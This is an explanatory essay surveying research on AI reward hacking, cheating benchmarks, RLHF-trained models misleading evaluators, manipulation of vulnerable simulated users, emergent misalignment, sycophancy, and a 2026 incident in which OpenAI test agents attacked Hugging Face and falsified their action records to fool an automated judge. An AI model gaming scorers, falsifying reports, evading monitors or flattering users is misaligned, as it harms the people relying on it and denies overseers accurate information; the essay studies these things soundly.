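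*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring those instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, and stronger models generally cheated more.

By late 2026 the situation had changed, at least for some developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

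The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
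| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Two of the most capable models available, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, are among those that cheat least on this test, which suggests that ability alone doesn't produce cheating. The large differences between developers suggest that how often a model cheats depends heavily on how the company trains it. However, even a 0.8% cheating rate would mean 8,000 cases in a million tasks, if ordinary use encouraged cheating as much as the test does.

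Counts of incidents outside the laboratory are weak evidence of how often they happen. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and an AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well.

### Is cheating becoming more or less common?

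More capable models may understand better what people want, which should reduce honest mistakes. A system that grasps why a city wants less crime is less likely to mistake a falling crime count for safety. But o3 cheated even though it could say that doing so went against the user's intentions. Understanding also doesn't improve steadily. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but it is the failure that the argument about proxies would predict.

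Comparisons between model generations provide better evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Google's Gemini 4 models also cheat much less on Gray Swan's test than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although these models may differ in size and purpose as well as age.

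Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite for the same two OpenAI models. In its simulated cybersecurity tests, a model could make unauthorised attacks on software belonging to outsiders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block attacks, so its results show what the model attempts, not what ordinary users would see. Still, the contradiction suggests that a developer can eliminate one kind of overreach while a closely related kind gets worse.

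OpenAI's own report on GPT-6.2 is also mixed. In the summary that Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions). But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its low score from Gray Swan may understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

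Cheating is also hard to measure, because most studies rely on people or language models to spot it, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, though a model may find others.

None of these tests has published results for both the models of 2025 and those of late 2026, so no single test can show a trend across that period. At most, the figures show a decline in familiar kinds of cheating at some leading developers, above all OpenAI. They do not show a decline across the industry, or in kinds of cheating that nobody has yet thought to test for. They also do not support the simple prediction that cheating rises with ability. Pan and colleagues and *ImpossibleBench* both found that pattern, but training has since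 reversed it on at least one broad test.

### AI compared with human institutions

If people cheat as much as machines do, handing work to AI may change little. English and Welsh police forces failed to record 19% of the crimes in the inspectors' sample, while GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The two figures measure different things, and much of the police failure was incompetence, but they are a reminder that the alternative to AI is seldom an honest and careful system. *What failure looks like* says the early stages of the failure it predicts would resemble corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably disagree about whether the aims of AI systems were much worse than those of shareholders.

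One reason AI might make the problem worse is that cheating would need fewer people to go along with it. Suppose a scheme to hide crimes needs 100 officers, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a reporter. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is 13%. If copies of one model do all the work and tend to behave alike, the chance that none objects could be close to 98%. Real officers influence one another, so 13% is too low for a force with a culture of silence. But replacing many people with one model still removes a safeguard that exists even if nobody planned it.

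The same uniformity makes repairs easier. Training police officers to record crime properly means teaching thousands of people, whereas a developer can correct a fault in every copy of a model with one update. But someone with the power to order that update must be able to see the fault.

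## How does gaming a measure turn into deceiving the people who check it?

Developers can fix a fault in an AI system only if it shows up in something they check, such as the system's answers, its reports on its own work or user ratings. When the reward depends on an overseer's opinion, anything that improves that opinion raises the reward, even if the work is no better. Trial and error can therefore teach a system to mislead its overseer. A more capable system might also plan its actions using predictions of what its overseer will believe. The evidence that training produces misleading output is older and broader than the evidence that AI systems plan to deceive.

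### When misleading pays better than improving

Suppose an inspector reads the robot police force's case reports and approves or rejects each one. Let *q* be the share of cases the robots handle properly, *t* the chance that she approves a report on a properly handled case, and *f* the chance that she approves a report on a badly handled one. The share of reports she approves is

*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

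The robots can raise this share by handling more cases properly, which increases *q*, or by writing more convincing reports about the cases they mishandle, which increases *f*. The table shows how much each change raises the share if *t* is 90% and *f* is 40%.

| Cases handled properly | Reports approved | Gain if *q* rises by 10 points | Gain if *f* rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 5 points | 1 point |
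| 50% | 65% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 20% | 50% | 5 points | 8 points |

Robots that are bad at their job gain much more from misleading the inspector than robots that are good at it. Misleading the inspector also becomes more attractive relative to doing better work when the inspector can barely tell good work from bad, because *t* and *f* are then close together and better work adds little to the total. The training algorithm responds only to the total, so it reinforces whichever change raises the total more easily.

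Checking reports more carefully and penalising any tricks found can reduce the number of misleading reports. But Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that penalising misbehaviour also rewards subtler misbehaviour. Suppose 100 reports use a crude trick, which the inspector catches 90% of the time, and 10 use a subtle one, which she catches 10% of the time. If training eliminates everything she catches, 10 crude and 9 subtle tricks remain. The penalty is worth imposing, since the number of misleading reports falls from 110 to 19. However, the share she catches also falls, from 83% to 52%, and further training will reinforce the tricks she misses. Ngo and colleagues expect overseers to find it hard to tell whether a later system behaves better or has only learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

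### Trial and error, or a plan

In a 2017 experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, people judged how well a simulated claw grabbed a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, where it only looked as if it was holding the ball, and the judges approved. Some of its early movements happened to look like a grasp, people rewarded them, and training made them more common. Nothing suggests that the system had any notion of a camera or a person.

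Planned deception requires what Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing what to do. For an AI system, this includes knowing which behaviour its overseers look for. A system that knows this could behave as intended most of the time and cheat only where it predicts nobody will notice. If the experimenters had added a second camera, the claw would have needed many more attempts to learn a new trick, whereas a planner that knew about the second camera could account for it on its first attempt.

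Selective cheating can arise without a plan, though. Ngo and colleagues mention small self-copying programs, called digital organisms, that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. They stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. Selection alone produced this, because organisms that behaved badly during an evaluation did not survive it.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that if a system has a fixed goal and sees no value in being corrected, then for almost any goal it will do better when its overseers are less likely to overrule it. It could lower that likelihood by obeying them, making itself indispensable, influencing them or removing them, and it would choose whichever set its goal back least. A goal of making everyone better off would rule out harming the population, but would only weakly discourage manipulating the few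 people in charge. If ten officials can overrule the robots in a city of a million people, their welfare is one part in 100,000 of the total.

Clark's argument assumes that the AI system has a fixed goal, and Clark accepts that it is unclear whether real systems do. A system that is unsure what people want, or expects to make mistakes, has a reason to keep its overseers well informed. But a system can learn by trial and error to produce misleading output without a fixed goal or a plan, so part of the argument about proxies holds without Clark's assumptions.

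### Convincing people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a small language model to answer questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. A second model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

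For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments on this task, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest available tests, which imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. In all three cases, people approved more of the model's answers after training, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct.

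| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that often passed every test an evaluator thought of. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether answers were correct, the models improved and misled people far less often.

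Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up writing *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original training code cut each story off after a few hundred words. In about 87% of cases, the text that was kept did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. In terms of the inspector's formula, the model being trained had almost no way to raise *q*, so it was left with raising *f*.

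Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories short again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. The code for the programming task also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that experiment.

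Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. That is true of much real oversight, but their paper does not mention cutting the passages, and no sensible developer would hide most of a story from a model that has to answer questions about it. The human evaluators in the original study had the whole passage and were still fooled more often, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. The experiment is therefore still good evidence that a model can learn to fool people when its reward comes from a judge who cannot check the facts. However, it is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect, and its percentages are probably too high.

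### Two users in a hundred

Chat services can also collect feedback directly from their users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel.

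Williams and colleagues then had another AI model screen the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from learning to lie about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the screening model was less likely to flag. This is the most direct experimental support for the claim that catching crude tricks encourages subtler ones, although screening often reduced harmful behaviour in the other settings.

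In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Only 2% of these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in this setting, so a developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the model had become safer.

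No real people took part. Llama 3 itself played most of the users. The descriptions of the vulnerable 2% suggested that they were gullible, but the model still learned to target them when the descriptions did not. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to each of them. In the experiments, a small minority of easily manipulated users was enough for a model to learn to manipulate them, but the experiments don't measure how large that minority is among real users. Micah Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues, which accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

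### From small cheats to larger ones

A system that learns one way of cheating might go on to cheat in ways that nobody rewarded. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were easy to game, starting with mild cheating such as flattery, and then checked whether the models would tamper with their own reward. According to Williams and colleagues' summary, the models did so only very rarely, and after a carefully designed sequence of tasks. The result shows that this progression can happen, but gives little reason to think it is common.

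Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a much stronger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave models information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, in the instructions or in invented documents added to the training data. They then trained the models on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

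Stopping the cheating itself, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks reduced or prevented the spread. The last measure, called inoculation prompting, presumably works because a model that cheats with permission is not learning to defy instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misbehaviour rose when models began to cheat, and that inoculation prompting kept it close to the level of models that never cheated. Models taught the same message through documents said, even under hostile questioning, that cheating was compatible with good behaviour, but they still became misaligned.

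Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with openly available models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report training four models on programming problems that had three built-in ways to cheat. When the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most training runs. When the models had learned about the cheats only from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models cheated but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did not.

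The wider misbehaviour was patchy. The table shows the Olmo models that learned about the cheats from documents, with two training runs for each.

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

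Most of the increase came from one test, which measured whether a model would frame a colleague. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the instructions, the larger GPT-OSS model misbehaved less after learning to cheat. In two of the four models, the invented documents alone raised misbehaviour before any cheating began, an effect Anthropic had not found. Cheating is therefore not the only possible cause of the misbehaviour, and whether it leads to other misbehaviour seems to depend on the model and how it learned to cheat.

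The fixes may also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave the wider misbehaviour in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it. A developer who tests a repaired model only on ordinary questions could miss it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The laboratory studies don't show whether AI systems would try to fool a judge if researchers hadn't set up the opportunity. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks did so on a large scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Within a few days they had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model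 that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a code as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of these tasks are unintentionally impossible. Within hours, agents with impossible tasks had worked out how to produce the codes without doing them. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a judge would examine the record of their actions and reject any code they had obtained improperly. OpenAI was not using such a judge, and according to METR, the agents could have received full marks by simply submitting the codes.

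Hundreds of agents spent days trying to find out how the scoring worked and how to fool it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find clues about the scoring. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scoring and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scoring, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

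At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% falsified parts of it, although every case METR found was a small test. They wrote openly in their reasoning that they wanted to fool the automated judge. Many also recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

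METR found much less sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. The examples were rare and weak, such as agents that described harmful submissions to Hugging Face in innocent-sounding terms. In one case, an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another refused, saying this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Much remains uncertain. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 records, many of them extremely long. GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material for them, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have described their deception too charitably. METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. The investigation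 also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Many agents stopped suddenly on 12 July for unknown reasons, so it is unclear whether they would have fooled the scoring system.

### Artificial set-ups and low rates

Critics can object that researchers usually find deception after building a situation that invites it. Wen and colleagues made this objection to earlier work, including that of Denison and colleagues, and then faced a version of it themselves. It also applies to MacDiarmid and colleagues, who told their models about the cheats, and to Williams and colleagues, who used simulated users. Such experiments can show that training is capable of producing deception, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

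The objection applies less to the Hugging Face incident, because nobody designed the test to provoke cheating. The conditions were still unusual. Many tasks were impossible, some agents could work for days, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally limit GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking. But developers often give agents hard tasks without knowing whether they are possible. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

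Low rates of tampering are reassuring only if training does not reinforce it. Suppose a system tampers with its reward once in 1,000 attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds because tampering scores well. After ten rounds, the system will tamper about half the time. If the tampering happens only in tests, or if overseers catch and penalise it, the rate need not grow.

Rates can also change sharply with the situation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the message board. But of the 533 already active there before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. METR studied only agents that had used the board, so these figures do not show how an average agent would have behaved. They suggest, though, that a low rate among isolated agents may not hold once agents can see what others are doing.

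### Is "deception" the right word?

In everyday use, deceiving people means intending them to believe something false. The claw in front of the camera produced a false belief, but almost certainly without intent. The same may be true of the models that learned to write convincing arguments for wrong answers. Calling them "misleading" describes their effect without assuming they intended it.

A model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of whether it had a plan. The manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always justified their harmful advice as good for the user, even where this required misreading the situation. Some of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained reasoned about how to solve a programming problem honestly and then cheated anyway. A model can therefore cheat without writing down a plan to cheat, and the reasons it does write down may not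 be what produced its behaviour.

Behaviour gives better evidence. A learned habit of misleading inspectors should continue unchanged when they start to check something new, at least until further training corrects it, whereas a system that plans should adapt as soon as it learns about the new check. The agents in the Hugging Face incident adapted to a check they had only read about. OpenAI never ran it, so it could not have rewarded or penalised anything they did during the test. Earlier training may have taught them to expect judges of this kind, but they still had to work out what this one would look for and how to satisfy it. "Attempted deception" seems a reasonable description, though the target was an automated judge and not a person.

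The distinction also affects which safeguards will work. Researchers had already developed a method that reads a model's internal activity to detect flawed programs. It scored 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own model, whose misleading programs had emerged from ordinary-looking training, and it did little better than guessing. This may be because nothing inside that model marked its programs as wrong. If so, a lie detector could clear the robot police force while its reports were still misleading the city, and the inspectors would have to investigate some of the cases themselves.

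## Is an overseer of AI like a king misled by flatterers?

Suppose a king rewards his advisers according to how much their reports please him. He likes praise for his judgement and dislikes news of a failed harvest. Over the years, the advisers who please him stay and the others leave. He no longer knows what is happening in his kingdom, but he feels well informed because he gets plenty of reports and they all agree with him.

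The king is the overseer, and his contentment is the proxy for how well he knows the state of his kingdom. He can be misled without being especially vain. Suppose he dismisses 20% of his frank advisers and 5% of the flatterers each year, and half of all new recruits are flatterers. The court will settle at about 80% flatterers, even if no adviser changes his behaviour. In good years frank advisers and flatterers bring similar news, so most of these dismissals will happen when things are going badly and the king most needs the truth.

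Christiano describes a similar situation in *What failure looks like*, where investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Eventually they have no real impact, but are surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they do. He contrasts increasing someone's knowledge with reducing their feeling of uncertainty, which the king's advisers are very good at.

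### Old advice for rulers

The Greek writer Plutarch discussed the problem about 1,900 years ago in *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*. He worried less about crude praise than about the flatterer who imitates a friend. Such a flatterer even fakes frankness, scolding his patron for trivial faults while ignoring serious ones. One of Plutarch's tests is to change your opinion and see whether your companion changes his to match.

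Researchers now run much the same test on AI models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair telling both sides of a quarrel. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini whether each story's narrator was in the wrong. With no special instructions, the model cleared both narrators in 25% of the pairs. This fell to 19% when they told it to put accuracy first, and rose to 63% when they told it to put agreement first.

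Machiavelli discusses flatterers in chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written around 1513. He argues that a prince can avoid flattery only by letting people know that the truth won't offend him, but that if everyone may speak frankly, he loses their respect. His solution is for the prince to let a few wise advisers speak freely, but only about what he asks them, and to ask them about everything. He adds that a prince who isn't wise himself cannot be well advised, because his advisers will pursue their own interests and he won't be able to tell. This is a serious problem for anyone overseeing an AI system that knows more than they do, since they may not know what to ask.

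### Why sensible employers get yes men

An employer who tries to pay for the truth can still end up with flatterers. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen when supervisors have to rely on their own judgement of a worker's performance. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men*, and the model applies easily to the king.

The king wants to know the size of the harvest. He has a rough impression of it, but an adviser could get a better estimate by doing the hard work of touring the farms. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the king can't pay for accuracy, but he can pay for an estimate close to his own impression. An adviser who has toured the farms will usually come closer than one who has made up a number, so paying for agreement is a reasonable way to pay for effort, provided the adviser doesn't know what the king thinks.

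Now suppose the adviser also hears gossip about the king's impression. The best-paid report is his best guess at that impression. If all the errors are independent and normally distributed, and nobody has any other information, this is

*ws* + (1 − *w*)*g*, with *w* = Var(gossip) / (Var(tour) + Var(king) + Var(gossip)),

where *s* is the estimate from the tour, *g* is the gossip, and each variance is that of the errors in the source named. In the following example, the tour suggests a harvest of 60,000 tonnes and the gossip is that the king believes 90,000. The tour has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10,000 tonnes and the king's impression one of 20,000. All figures in the table are in thousands of tonnes, and the last two columns are typical values over many harvests.

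| Typical error in the gossip | Adviser's report | Gap between report and king's impression | Error in report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 60 | 22 | 10 |
| 22 | 75 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 85 | 9 | 19 |
| None | 90 | 0 | 20 |

As advisers hear better gossip about what the king thinks, their reports move closer to his opinion and become less accurate about the harvest. An adviser who knows exactly what the king thinks has no reason to visit the farms, because the king pays him for repeating that opinion.

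Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to avoid incentive pay so that workers stay honest. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. That offers some hope for AI, because developers can design a reward however they like. However, they rarely know as much about their situation as economists' models assume.

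Hanson objects instead that if Prendergast were right, bosses would hide their opinions until the last moment, whereas the bosses of yes men usually make theirs clear. He suggests that these bosses' own superiors judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them.

Chatbot users also reveal their opinions, often by how they ask a question, and some services add a stored profile of the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages that called for some correction or pushback. Placing a matching user profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This fits the yes-man model, although the experiment did not examine why the models agreed more.

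### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

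Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

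OpenAI made the king's mistake on a small scale when it gave more weight to satisfied users than to its uneasy experts. But it noticed the problem within days and could return to the old version. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an early assessment, and the company published no experiment showing how much the ratings contributed.

### How much do models flatter?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people who answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these.

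They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves as 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The 2025 preprint of the study reports that these participants rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. In a separate experiment with invented conflicts, flattery had much the same effect whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply.

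The king in the story is also most satisfied with his flatterers when they serve him worst, and there is some evidence of a similar pattern among AI users outside experiments. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. In rare cases, conversations undermined users' ability to make decisions, and those users at first rated the conversations positively.

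Naveed and Fain found that flattery is not always so harmful, or so popular. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering, and compared these versions with the ordinary model. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60% and the very flattering version 9%. All four scored about the same on general knowledge questions without such pressure.

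In the user studies, 200 people discussed political topics with one of the versions, and 198 others used one for feedback on their emails. After the discussions, people rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. But they did not rate the flattering versions higher than the ordinary one, which suggests that beyond some point, more flattery does not increase approval. The final emails were about equally good with every version, and people changed their opinions about equally often. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its tone.

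Models have also changed since Cheng and colleagues ran their tests. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It reports that after it changed its training data, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and that the improvement carried over to other subjects.

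These percentages all depend on how researchers measure sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that phrasing a user's claim as a question can change the result substantially. It also cites a concern that researchers usually score sycophancy with an AI judge that nobody has checked against human perceptions. Cheng and colleagues did validate their judge, as did Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose judge agreed with people in about 92% of cases.

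### Do models learn to flatter from ratings?

In the analogy, advisers flatter the king because he rewards it. If the same holds for AI, models learn sycophancy mainly from human approval, but the evidence for that is mixed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied three collections of human choices between AI answers. In one, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of almost 11 points. The gap was about 9 points in another collection and only 1.5 in the third. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.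 Whether ratings reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they think they are judging.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. A model usually learns from a mass of ordinary text, then from example conversations, and then from people's preferences. After the example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

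In the analogy of the king, these advisers were flatterers before they came to court. The models may have learned flattery from their example conversations, since larger models wrote many of them, and developers had already trained those larger models on human preferences. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence. Their results also come from small models, and do not rule out that rewarding approval can make flattery worse, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

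### King Lear's problem

A king can also be wrong about an adviser who has never flattered him. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky describes the "King Lear problem", which is that it is hard to know how others will behave once they have power over you if you have seen them only while you had power over them.

In Shakespeare's play, Lear asks his three daughters to declare their love before he divides his kingdom. He gives it to the two who flatter him, and they turn on him once they have it. Flattery explains why Lear chose badly, but banning it would not have solved Karnofsky's problem. A daughter who had given honest reports for twenty years could still become a tyrant once nobody could remove her, and a courtier who flatters every day may not want the throne. We therefore learn little about how an AI system would use power by measuring its sycophancy.

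Karnofsky compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal. The company's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that road tests helped regulators find out. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system, because it would mean giving the system a real chance to seize control.

He also retells an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some only want to keep the child happy, and some want to steal the money. All of them may do well when the child interviews them. The king in the original analogy has hired people who want to keep him happy, while Lear has handed his kingdom to people who want it for themselves.

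### Advisers without ambitions

A courtier flatters to get something, such as a title or a pension. An AI system may aim only at its reward, or may have no aims at all, just habits that scored well. In one way this is better for the overseer, because a system without aims of its own is not plotting anything, and a better reward may be enough to change its habits.

Flattery is also harder to detect when an AI system has learned to mislead out of habit. A king can ask what an adviser stands to gain, but such a system has no motive to uncover. It may also contain no sign that its answer is wrong, whereas a courtier usually knows the truth he is hiding.

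Even good intentions would not fully prevent flattery. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends projects and wants almost the same things as the decision-maker, except that the adviser gives no weight to what the decision-maker could gain by rejecting every project. In some cases this difference is enough to make the adviser recommend a project that looks better, even though both would prefer another.

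### Rivals and outside evidence

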